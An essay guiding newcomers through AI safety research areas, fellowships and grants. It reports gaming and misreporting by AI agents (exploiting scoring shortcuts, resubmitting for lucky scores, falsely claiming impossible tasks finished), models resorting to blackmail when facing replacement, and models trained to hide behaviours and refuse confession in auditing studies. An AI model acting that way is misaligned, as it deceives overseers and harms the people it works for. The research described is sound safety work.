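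In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's tests and the company data measure different kinds of work, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong. But it means a newcomer can't assume an agent will manage every task shorter than 27 hours. Whether the answer is easy to check is a better guide than the task's length.

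AI agents already do useful alignment research on problems where a program can check the answer. Wen and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result closed 23% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in five days, for about $18,000.

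Chen and colleagues then used agents to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

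The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts at each fault. But that many attempts is affordable with agents, since each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Raising a benchmark score on a small model is therefore no longer a good project for most newcomers, although it meets nearly all the criteria above.

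That leaves choosing questions, judging results and directing agents. Choosing a question increasingly means deciding what to measure, because agents can find methods themselves. When Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a researcher's idea and 30 without one, the two groups did about equally well. But Wen and colleagues got better results by giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction, which kept the agents from all trying the same few things. So people may still help by adding variety, but they don't seem to need better ideas for methods than the agents have.

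Agents are weaker at inventing measurements. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so newcomers probably won't keep this advantage for long.

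Someone also has to judge whether a result is real. In one of Wen and colleagues' mathematics tests, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so it could score well without solving the research problem. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks their agents found. When they tried one of the best methods on a production model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

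Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to become harder to catch. Training on human feedback rewards agents for work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a secret test of scheming "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

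Directing agents means breaking a question into tasks with checkable results, deciding which to run, and stopping those that aren't making progress. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Newcomers tend to have the least experience of this work, and they have fewer chances to learn it if agents do all the smaller tasks.

The more hopeful view is that agents make newcomers much more productive. An engineer who doesn't know an area's software can get an experiment running far sooner, and one person can run as many experiments as a small team once did. Wen and colleagues suggest using agents to find out how well a research direction would work with a given amount of computing time, which used to take a lot of human effort. They also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken.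 An Anthropic fellow led Chen and colleagues' study, though fellows there have more help and computing power than most newcomers.

This view is convincing for newcomers who can check the agents' output, but those who can't will get wrong answers faster. Experienced researchers and companies have the same agents, so being able to run an experiment is less of an advantage than it used to be. Neither study compared newcomers working with and without agents, so the size of the benefit is still a guess.

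Before committing to a project, a newcomer can have an agent try it for a weekend. If the agent finishes and the result survives checking, the newcomer can publish it and move on to the next question it raises. If the result looks plausible but the newcomer can't tell whether it is right, they need more background or a mentor first. If the agent fails for a reason they can identify, the remaining work may make a good project. For the lie detector, an agent could probably run most of the comparison, and the engineer would decide which kinds of lies and which changes to the model are worth testing.

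### Testing a project before committing

Steinhardt recommends starting with the steps most likely to reveal failure per unit of time spent on them. Many people instead begin with the steps they already know how to do. Steinhardt used to do this, and often finished all the easy parts before reaching an obstacle that ruined the plan. After switching, Steinhardt went from making little progress for over a year to completing a project every four months on average, although other changes also contributed.

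Suppose the lie-detector project has two steps and ends if either one fails. Checking whether the detector catches a second set of lies takes one week and has a 40% chance of failing. Training the model further in a dozen different ways and repeating the tests takes six weeks and has a 20% chance of failing.

- With the short step first, the expected time is 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.6 weeks.
- With the long step first, it is 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8 weeks.

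The chance of success is 48% in either order, but starting with the short step saves an average of 2.2 weeks per project. If the engineer kept starting similar projects until one succeeded, they would need about 9.6 weeks on average with the short step first and 14.2 with the long step first.

For a project with more steps, the engineer can divide each step's chance of failure by the number of weeks it takes and start with the step that has the highest result. This gives 40% per week for the short step and 3.3% for the long one. The method assumes that steps fail independently and that a failure becomes clear only at the end of a step. If a failure could become clear at any time, Steinhardt would use the rate −ln(p)/t, where p is the step's chance of success and t is its length in weeks. The rates are then 0.51 and 0.04 per week, so the order stays the same.

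A long step often has a shorter version that would reveal some of the same failures. For example, the engineer could run a pilot that trains the model further in one way instead of twelve. If the pilot would catch half of the long step's failures, it has a 10% chance of saving six weeks, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than 0.6 weeks (three working days), unless the engineer can reuse the work. A one-day pilot after the short step would reduce the expected time from 4.6 weeks to about 4.4.

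Steinhardt also recommends testing a version of the method that cheats. The engineer could build a new detector using examples from the changed model, which the original detector never had. If the new detector fails, the original is unlikely to work. For a theoretical problem, a good pilot is to look for a counterexample in the smallest case. Someone working on the shutdown problem could describe a system that makes two decisions and can build one copy of itself, then have a computer check every possible plan.

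Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their agents. Agents that could choose their own steps ran quick, small-scale tests first and got better results than agents with a fixed workflow, which pushed them into full experiments too early.

The probabilities in these calculations will be rough, and Steinhardt only sorts them into broad groups. Time is easier to estimate. After some practice, Steinhardt's time estimates were off by about 30% on average. Keeping a daily log of predicted and actual times can help a newcomer improve within a few weeks.

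Before seeing any results, a newcomer should also decide when to stop, because it is easy to find reasons to continue afterwards. Rules for the lie-detector project might look like this.

1. After the first week, stop if the detector is right less than 65% of the time on the second set of lies, where guessing would give 50%.
2. If a step takes twice as long as planned, pause and estimate the remaining time and the chance of success again, ignoring the time already spent.
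3. After three failed attempts, write down what they have in common. Continue only with a change that deals with that cause. Steinhardt once spent months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, despite having enough data to notice it weeks into the work.
4. After four weeks, show everything to the mentor. Stop if neither person can say what another month would add.
5. If someone else publishes the answer, spend a day deciding whether to test it on other models. If that wouldn't add much, stop.

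Stopping a project doesn't show that the approach is hopeless. The engineer may have tried one poor version of it, and should mention that possibility when writing up the result.

### Common failures and their signs

Newcomers often choose what is easiest to measure. One sign of this is a project description that names a benchmark but not the behaviour it should measure. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model's score on a single benchmark didn't generalise, so they made their agents improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, then tested the results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. A newcomer can do this on a smaller scale by setting one test aside at the start and running it only at the end.

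Newcomers also often repeat known work by accident. A newcomer who can't name the three closest papers and say what each left open probably hasn't searched enough. Agents can make this worse because they tend to choose familiar methods. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy followed the approach of one 2023 paper. It helps to search under several names and write to an author of the closest paper. Newcomers should also open every paper that a model cites, because models sometimes make up plausible titles. Deliberately repeating an experiment can still be a good first project, since the newcomer can compare the result with a known answer.

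Some questions can't be settled by any result. For example, people on both sides of "Do language models really have goals?" could explain almost any behaviour. A newcomer can recognise such a question because they would draw the same conclusion whatever happened. Before running an experiment, they should write down two possible results and what a sceptic would conclude from each. A better question might be whether a model finds another way to finish its task in at least half of 50 cases where something blocks its first plan.

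People who rely on agents can also end up with results they don't understand. A number they can't trace to a particular run is a clear warning sign. The danger is greater when the task is impossible and the agent doesn't report this. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. Before believing a surprising success, a newcomer should read the scoring code and rerun the experiment from the beginning.

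## What newcomers have achieved in each research area

The best-documented successes by newcomers come from fellowships, in which an experienced researcher usually suggests the question and an organisation pays for the computing. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's programme since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 65% of them have published work from it. A fellowship is only a rough sign that someone is new, because some fellows have already done research in the field. But few unsupported newcomers leave any public record, so fellows' papers are the main evidence for most areas.

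### Interpretability

A newcomer to interpretability needs programming skills, some linear algebra and a model whose internal signals they can read. Small open-weight models are suitable and run on one rented chip. Anthropic's fellows released a free tool that draws attribution graphs, which partly reveal the steps a supported model took to reach a particular output. Users can also change a feature (an internal signal that seems to stand for a concept) and see whether the output changes as they expected. This easy access probably helps explain why interpretability has more papers than any other safety topic.

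For years the most ambitious goal in interpretability was to reverse-engineer a whole network and explain everything it computes. Many researchers now have narrower aims. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes work that starts from a concrete safety problem, such as detecting a hidden goal, and applies lightweight tools to it. These tools include probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals, and steering, which adds a pattern to those signals to change what the model does. Researchers judge a tool by how well it performs on a test task, even if much of the network remains unexplained. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

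The practical approach suits newcomers because they can tell within days whether a tool works. But a tool may do well on the test task for reasons that won't hold in a more capable model. Fully understanding a model was supposed to guard against that, so people who expect models to become deceptive still have a reason to pursue it.

Researchers also disagree about whether interpretability tools find anything that careful questioning would miss. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), a project led by Anthropic fellows, tested this.

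1. They trained the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional AI system with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty in world politics.
2. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing it.
3. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of preventing confession gave 56 models.
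4. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It finished with ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

With 13 sets of tools, that makes 11,648 investigations. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |
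| Having it write the user's next message, with prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of its answer, with prompts from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second AI model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. The five interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For models that had learned from conversations, average success stayed at about 34%. Tools that helped on easy targets often made results worse on models with the stronger training.

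A better investigator might get more out of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that theirs sometimes neglected a useful tool, mistook noise for a signal or failed to turn good evidence into a guess. The hidden behaviours were also planted, and a flaw that develops during ordinary training could leave different traces. So the study doesn't show that interpretability is useless for auditing, but it does mean that anyone proposing a new tool should compare it with good prompting before claiming an advance.

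That comparison is now easy to run, because Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the investigator and the training data. Further progress is harder because nobody has a large set of naturally occurring hidden flaws with known answers. Outsiders also can't read the internal signals of the leading closed models, so a newcomer usually has to develop a method on Llama and hope it works on them too.

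### Evaluations and model organisms

Someone can test a company's model through its public interface without any chips of their own, but they need an account, enough money for the queries, and the patience to rule out ordinary explanations for an alarming answer. The best-known project of this kind by Anthropic's fellows is a study of agentic misalignment, in which a model acting for a company acts against it. The fellows put 16 leading models from several developers into simulated companies where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. Some models learned that the company planned to replace them, while others had a goal that conflicted with the company's. Models from different developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

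The study showed that this failure isn't specific to one company's training. It is much weaker evidence of how often a model would do this at work, because the fellows designed the situations to pressure the models. Designing a scenario that is both realistic and informative is now the hard part. A newcomer will add little by writing a more lurid version of the same scenario, but could show what causes the behaviour by changing one feature at a time.

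Fellows have also tested dangerous capabilities. In one project they built agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Separately, the agents found two previously unknown flaws. Feedback here is unusually reliable, since an attack on a test copy either extracts the money or fails.

Another group of fellows contributed to Petri, an auditing agent that turns a short instruction into a long conversation designed to probe a model. *AuditBench* later used Petri, which is better evidence of its value than publication alone. With Petri's summaries, the investigator in *AuditBench* had an overall success rate of only 30.9%, slightly worse than with ordinary chat. But it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with the summaries, compared with 17 with chat, so the two methods seem to catch different faults.

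Model organisms, the deliberately flawed models, cost more than queries but still very little. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a run that made a model misaligned used 4,100 training examples and took 20–75 minutes on one high-end chip. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, a run costs $1 to $3.75, and 100 runs cost at most $375, not counting testing the results.

In their work on subliminal learning, the fellows used a simple experiment to show that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls, for example, generates sequences of numbers. Researchers remove anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names owls more often when asked for its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned them. According to Anthropic's summary, the same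 process can transmit misalignment, but it works only when teacher and student share a base model. If so, a developer who trains one model on the output of another with the same base can't rely on a filter to keep out the teacher's faults.

A University of Chicago team later found that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on small open-weight models with 10,000 number sequences per dataset. They varied the rank of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. The rank sets how large that addition can be. The effect was weak at very low ranks, strongest at middle ones and weak again at high ones. It disappeared when they trained all the weights.

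It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student learned to prefer wolves under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It named wolves in 98% of answers under that prompt, but in less than 1% under a prompt that called it Qwen. In another test, the team switched on the learned addition only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt, and this restored most of the effect.

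These results suggest that subliminal learning is a less dependable way to transmit faults than it appeared in the first study. The question remains open for OpenAI's models, in which the original researchers also found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Newcomers can learn as much from the follow-up as from the discovery, because it built on a surprising published result, used models that fit on modest hardware, and addressed a question whose answer would be useful either way.

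### Alignment training and scalable oversight

Open-weight models are good enough for studying how training generalises. A newcomer can teach a model some rules, change one part of the training and see which behaviours remain. Checking whether a company's own models share a weakness found this way requires access to the company's training data and methods, which outsiders almost never get.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how much researchers can do with open-weight models. The three lead authors may or may not count as newcomers, but they worked at a nonprofit rather than a large AI company. They studied alignment midtraining, in which developers train a model on documents about the values it should have before teaching it to act as an assistant. Developers hope the model will then apply those values in situations that its later training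 never covered. Anthropic's fellows had published a version of this method, called model spec midtraining.

Baines and colleagues invented a world in which the model assigns ships to trade routes. In one version, the model read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and in another it read about dispatchers who maximise profit. It then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The team then tested it on cases where the motives conflicted.

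| Motive in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples | Followed it after 2% of examples favoured the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

The documents worked when nothing contradicted them, but 164 conflicting examples undid much of the effect of 190 million tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of one). The altered model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and a stated preference for following rules over making money, so questions about its values alone would not have revealed the change.

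The documents were also a poor substitute for examples. When the later training demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, training first on documents about all seven raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when demonstrations of those two rules were also removed from the documents.

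Training all the weights of the largest model, which has about 110 billion parameters, takes many chips. But models with 12 and 27 billion parameters were also sensitive to conflicting examples, so a newcomer could repeat the main experiment with fewer chips. A model with 4 billion parameters would be too small, because midtraining had no effect on it at any dose the team tried. Someone who tested only that model might have wrongly concluded that the method never works.

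Baines and colleagues say their methods probably differ from current practice at leading companies. They used a short course of assistant training and left out much of what companies do afterwards. The method of later training also mattered. In one experiment, after learning from examples, the charter-trained model was 34 points more likely than a control model to follow the charter, but only 8 points more likely after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The study is good evidence that midtraining can fail in this way, but weak evidence that any company's version does.

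Newcomers inside a company can test training methods on its own models, as Chen and colleagues did in a study led by a fellow. Another fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic calls this "a key component" of its safeguards for models that might help people build dangerous weapons. This is the clearest case here of a company adopting a newcomer's result, although the claim comes from Anthropic itself.

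Newcomers have achieved less in scalable oversight. An outsider can rent chips, have a weak model supervise a stronger one, as Wen and colleagues' agents did, and get a score within hours. But that score doesn't show whether people could supervise a system much more capable than themselves. Debate experiments with human judges come closer to that problem, but they are slow and expensive because the judges must be recruited and paid. A newcomer without company backing could still study when judges make mistakes on questions with known answers.

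### Corrigibility and agent foundations

Theory needs little computing, but it does need mathematics or philosophy and someone willing to criticise early drafts. The Corrigibility Research Fund's grants are one of the few records of who attempts it. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, manages the fund as an unpaid volunteer, and Lightcone Infrastructure hosts the fund. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 in grants and prizes that year, with typical grants of $5,000–35,000. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* lists the eight recipients.

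| Recipient | Background | Project | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn | Graduate student | A test of corrigible behaviour, and training a model to have corrigibility as its only goal | $35,000 |
| Jared Glover | Founder of a robotics company | How models represent corrigibility internally | $20,000 |
| Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | Philosophy graduate and economist | A formal definition, with computer-checked proofs | $20,000 |
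| Florian Dietz | Independent alignment researcher | A separate channel through which a model can report its own misbehaviour | $20,000 |
| Rubi Hudson | Alignment researcher with a new research group | Predictions that reveal what drives an agent's choices | $20,000 |
| Alfaxad Eyembe | AI engineer | Games that illustrate corrigibility | $12,500 |
| Ben Saudek | Undergraduate in mathematics and philosophy | Training an open-weight model to be corrigible | $3,000 |
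| Nick R. | Physician | A pilot study of AI systems that override people for their own good | $1,500 |

Everyone except Dietz and Hudson seems to be new to the field, so newcomers received $92,000 of the $132,000. Only two of the projects, Hudson's and Wang and Liu's, are mainly theoretical, partly because of what people proposed. Harms writes in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* that almost nobody proposed philosophical work, a mathematical formalisation or a study of how corrigibility training might affect the welfare of AI systems.

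Many applicants wanted to show that current chatbots sometimes behave incorrigibly, which Harms considers easy and not very interesting. Harms also found that people often confuse corrigibility with control, in which a system has no choice but to obey. A corrigible system would want to help people correct it, for instance by pointing out its own flaws before anyone asks. A newcomer who understands that difference has an advantage over many other applicants.

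The fund also pays for finished work. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, announced $48,000 in prizes in September, after $27,000 in July, for about two dozen researchers in all. With the first grants, the total is $207,000, already more than the promised minimum, and Harms planned over $60,000 more in prizes for December. The fund deliberately passed over several of the best-known thinkers on corrigibility, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, in favour of less established people still working on the subject.

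One $14,000 prize went to *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), written at the University of Toronto. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. Most goals aren't corrigible, because a system is more likely to achieve its goal if nobody changes it. According to the paper's conference version, earlier research had not found goals that were both corrigible and competitive with ordinary ones. Hudson's method can turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version without making the system worse at its task. The system predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up. If its reward depends on that prediction, it gains nothing by actually preventing them.

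Harms called this perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, but did not consider any of the year's publications a huge leap. Theorists rely on such judgments in place of experimental scores, and one way to make them less arbitrary is to check a proposal against a list of requirements. For example, a shutdown proposal should make the system stop when asked, give it no reason to press its own off-switch, extend the same property to any systems it builds, and leave it otherwise good at its job. Finding a case where a proposal fails one of these requirements is progress, because other researchers then know what to avoid.

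Proofs give a firmer check, and Wang and Liu plan to verify theirs in Lean, a proof-checking language. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition, but experts must still decide whether the definition captures what they mean by corrigibility. Harms adds that the fund avoids theory that is incompatible with machine learning or too esoteric to interest the people who make decisions about real systems.

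Harms openly acknowledges that one person's opinion decides who gets the money, but says applicants don't have to share the fund's view of corrigibility. As a check, Harms had the AI model Claude rate 93 applications independently. They agreed on 73%, though Harms pointed out that labelling every application "not promising" would have done better. When only one of them thought an application was promising, Harms adopted Claude's view about two-thirds of the time. First impressions are evidently unreliable, so a rejection is weak evidence that an idea is bad. Harms had turned down early proposals from several of the successful applicants, who then submitted better ones.

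It is too soon to count the grants as successes, since the fund doesn't require results before 2027. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports that 118 people or teams entered an earlier contest on corrigibility and on goals that fail to carry over from training. Seven of them, or 6%, won main prizes of $5,000–16,000, about the same success rate as in the fund's first round.

### Governance, forecasting and policy

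A newcomer to policy research needs to understand how a particular institution makes decisions and write something its staff can use. People with experience in law, government or a regulated industry may therefore start ahead of those who know more about AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) accepts people from various professions. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 fellows who worked there from January to April, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents another 16 from June to August. Each fellow did a research project under an expert's supervision. Some extended earlier work, while others chose a subject that was new to them.

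It remains unclear whether any of these 52 fellows has changed a law or a company's policy, which is much harder than completing a supervised project. The winter projects ended only in April 2026, and legislation often takes years. To trace a project's influence, someone would have to find the fellow's report, look for an official document or company policy that cites it or uses a distinctive proposal from it, and check that nobody else had made the same proposal earlier. Officials often use advice without citing it, so a failed search wouldn't show that the work had no effect.

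Links between projects can be easier to trace in forecasting and descriptive research. McAleese's 2022 list of AI safety organisations contributed to 80,000 Hours' widely quoted estimate of 400 people, and ErnestScribbler's check of METR's time horizons reused METR's existing data. Neither author is necessarily a newcomer, but a newcomer could attempt either kind of project in a few weeks, and readers could quickly point out mistakes.

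Lack of access limits what newcomers can do in the rest of the area. An outsider rarely knows which decision an official has to make next month, or what a company does in private to follow its own safety policy. A supervisor with good contacts can supply some of this information. A newcomer without one can respond to a public consultation, which at least has a fixed question, a deadline and a reader.

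### The areas compared

The ratings below are judgments based on the projects above and the earlier estimates of how many people work on each topic. Entry cost leaves out the researcher's living expenses.

| Area | Entry cost | Speed of feedback | Crowding | Evidence of newcomer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Low: one rented chip and free tools | Hours to days | High | Strong: attribution-graph tools, *AuditBench* |
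| Evaluations and model organisms | Low: queries, or a few dollars for each training run | Hours to days | Medium to high | Strong: agentic misalignment, subliminal learning, Petri |
| Alignment training | Medium: larger models and many runs | Days | High | Good, mostly inside Anthropic |
| Scalable oversight | Medium, or high with human judges | Hours on small models, weeks with people | Low | Weak |
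| Corrigibility and agent foundations | Very low for theory, low for experiments | Weeks to months | Low, but many applicants for each grant | Early: six newcomer projects funded, results still to come |
| Governance, forecasting and policy | Low, but contacts matter | Weeks for forecasts, months or years for policy | Medium | Unclear: 52 recent fellows, no adopted result traced |

Evaluations and model organisms look like the best choice for a newcomer who can program but has no access to a company's models. The work is cheap and produces results quickly, and other researchers have used what newcomers produced. A mathematician with a good mentor might still do better in corrigibility, where far fewer people work and a single counterexample can matter.

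The column on newcomer success is too optimistic, because published successes are a selected sample. Anthropic's announcement names six pieces of work, presumably among the best by more than 200 fellows. Up to 35% of the fellows had published nothing from the programme, though some may still be writing. Anthropic chose the fellows from a larger pool of applicants and gave them about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over a four-month project, so the 65% who published are a poor guide to the chances of someone working alone. People who try a project on their own and give up don't appear in any of these figures.

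Mentors also deserve part of the credit. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. *AuditBench* had eleven authors, five of whom were Anthropic staff. Such papers are good evidence that newcomers can carry out a well-chosen project, but little evidence about whether they can choose one. Choosing projects well matters more now that AI agents can do much of the work of carrying them out.

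The corrigibility grants are a better test because applicants proposed their own questions, although Harms helped several of them improve their proposals. Harms also named nine applicants who came close to getting a grant. In 2027, someone could compare the work of those nine with that of the eight recipients. The groups are too small for statistics, and some of the nine may find money elsewhere, but the comparison would include both people who failed and people who succeeded.

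## Ways into the field and what limits them

Most newcomers need someone to pay for their time, and many also need a mentor. A fellowship provides both for a few months. Other people start with a grant, a doctorate or an ordinary job. A few routes are specifically for people with long careers in other fields. The table shows what each route offered in late 2026.

| Route | Length | Pay | Selection rate | What happens afterwards |
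|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | About 12 weeks | $19,200, housing and food, plus $24,000 for computing | 5.7% | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | A stipend, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | About 1.6% | Over 35% join Anthropic |
| SPAR | One part-time cohort, online | None | About 18% | No overall figure, but some go on to MATS |
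| BlueDot career transition grant | Varies | $20,000–200,000 | Not public | Not public |
| Doctorate | Usually 4–6 years | Usually a university stipend | Varies by department | No figure for AI safety |
| Direct hiring | Depends on the job | A salary | Rarely public | Already working in the field |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | $155,000–285,000 a year | Not public; up to 30 places a year | No figure yet |

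MATS opens applications for its summer 2027 fellowship on 17 December. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 got offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, and 6.4% of those who chose the empirical track got an offer, compared with 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy.

The Anthropic acceptance rate is less certain. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) takes it from a guide posted on LessWrong in May, which put it at about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications. The same guide gave rates of 3–10% for other selective full-time programmes and about 20% for part-time remote ones.

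A programme's acceptance rate is a poor guide to whether it will take a particular person. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag applied to seven programmes, spent about 60 hours on the applications and got three offers. One was from ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge that yeedrag believed accepted about 1% of applicants. MATS, which yeedrag had heard accepted 8% that round, rejected them after a work test. SPAR also rejected them, but reversed its decision after two mentors asked why yeedrag wasn't on their projects.

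Newcomers can apply for jobs without doing a fellowship first. Coefficient Giving refers people who want full-time work to 80,000 Hours' job board and says its grantees are hiring across the field. Some jobs pay well. In November, the company that organises the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds was offering engineers $250,000–350,000. But employers rarely reveal how many people apply, so newcomers can't compare the odds of getting a job with those of getting a fellowship.

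A doctorate gives someone years to learn the mathematics that theoretical work needs, and a supervisor to teach them. But a student who starts in autumn 2027 might finish in 2032, and the median respondent at the February 2026 summit saw an even chance of AGI by 2033. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD for its fellowship, and BlueDot Impact generally won't pay for one because it considers other routes more direct. For someone who expects AGI soon, a doctorate makes sense mainly if the research they do as a student would be worth doing even without the degree.

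Experienced people can skip the junior programmes. MATS residents pursue their own research agendas with no preset limit on computing power. Larkin also lists the Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. GovAI has a London track for people who work in communications, policy, operations or programme management.

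### Grants open to individuals

These grants were open to individuals in November 2026. The figures for funders other than BlueDot come from Manifund.

| Grant | Size | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grant | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days |
| BlueDot career transition grant | $20,000–200,000 | About 2 weeks |
| BlueDot seed grant, for a new project or organisation | $20,000–200,000 | About 4 weeks |
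| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | Mostly $25,000–150,000 | About a week |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not public | First response within 21 days |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–150,000 | 6–8 weeks, or longer at busy times |
| Halcyon Futures career transition grant | Up to $500,000 | Not public |

BlueDot makes by far the most grants. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* reports 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. Its *Career Transition Grants* reports 84 grants worth $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each. Both programmes also cover biosecurity. BlueDot doesn't publish the number of applications, so it's unclear how hard it is to get a grant.

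Applicants for BlueDot's transition grants need evidence that they have already begun, such as recent research, writing or strong work in another field. A newcomer without any could use a rapid grant to produce some first. Transition grant recipients must work on the transition full-time, send weekly updates and return unspent money if they get a full-time job. BlueDot also asks applicants what the money would change. This is the right question for a funder to ask, although applicants have a reason to exaggerate.

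Individuals now depend more on BlueDot for funding. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100–200 grants a year until 2024 but closed in August 2026, and its successor had published no grants by November. Coefficient Giving handed its career transition programme to BlueDot in September, and the Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship. These changes particularly affect people in China and India, because BlueDot can't send money to either country.

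### What happens to alumni

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* provides the broadest evidence on careers, covering 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. About 80% were working in AI safety. Only 12.4% had done an earlier fellowship, so most fellows seem to come from outside the usual series of programmes. A further 11.1% did another fellowship afterwards, which Clay considers inefficient. One commenter thought it reasonable that some people need six months of support to change careers and others only three.

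MATS reports similar retention. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* said that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded organisations. The current figure for alumni working in the field is 75%, among those from before 2026. This may not be a real decline, because the two figures cover different cohorts and are based on slightly different definitions of the field.

Clay's 80% is approximate. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and admits to "eyeballing it". The dataset includes people still on a fellowship and leaves out anyone who didn't list their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has left for an unrelated job has less reason to list it. If the dataset covered half of all alumni, and only half of the alumni it missed had stayed, the true rate would be 65%.

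Even exact retention figures wouldn't show that the fellowships caused these careers, because programmes choose skilled people who already want to work in the field. Many of them would have entered it another way. As with the corrigibility grants, a better test would compare fellows with people who almost got a place. For summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants; 126 got offers and 63 were waitlisted. MATS could compare what the two groups are doing two years later.

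If 75% of those with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list were later working in the field, about 95 people with offers would be in the field, but the fellowship would have added only about 19 of them. The stipend and computing budget for summer 2027 come to $43,200 per fellow. At those rates, the programme would cost about $58,000 for each fellow who stays in the field and $288,000 for each person it added, excluding housing and staff.

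One cohort is barely large enough for this comparison. With those numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap would run from about 1 to 29 points. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, and combining a year's cohorts would reduce the sampling error from about 7 points to 4. The comparison would still overstate the effect, because mentors presumably ranked the best candidates highest. Selecting among borderline applicants by lottery would solve that problem.

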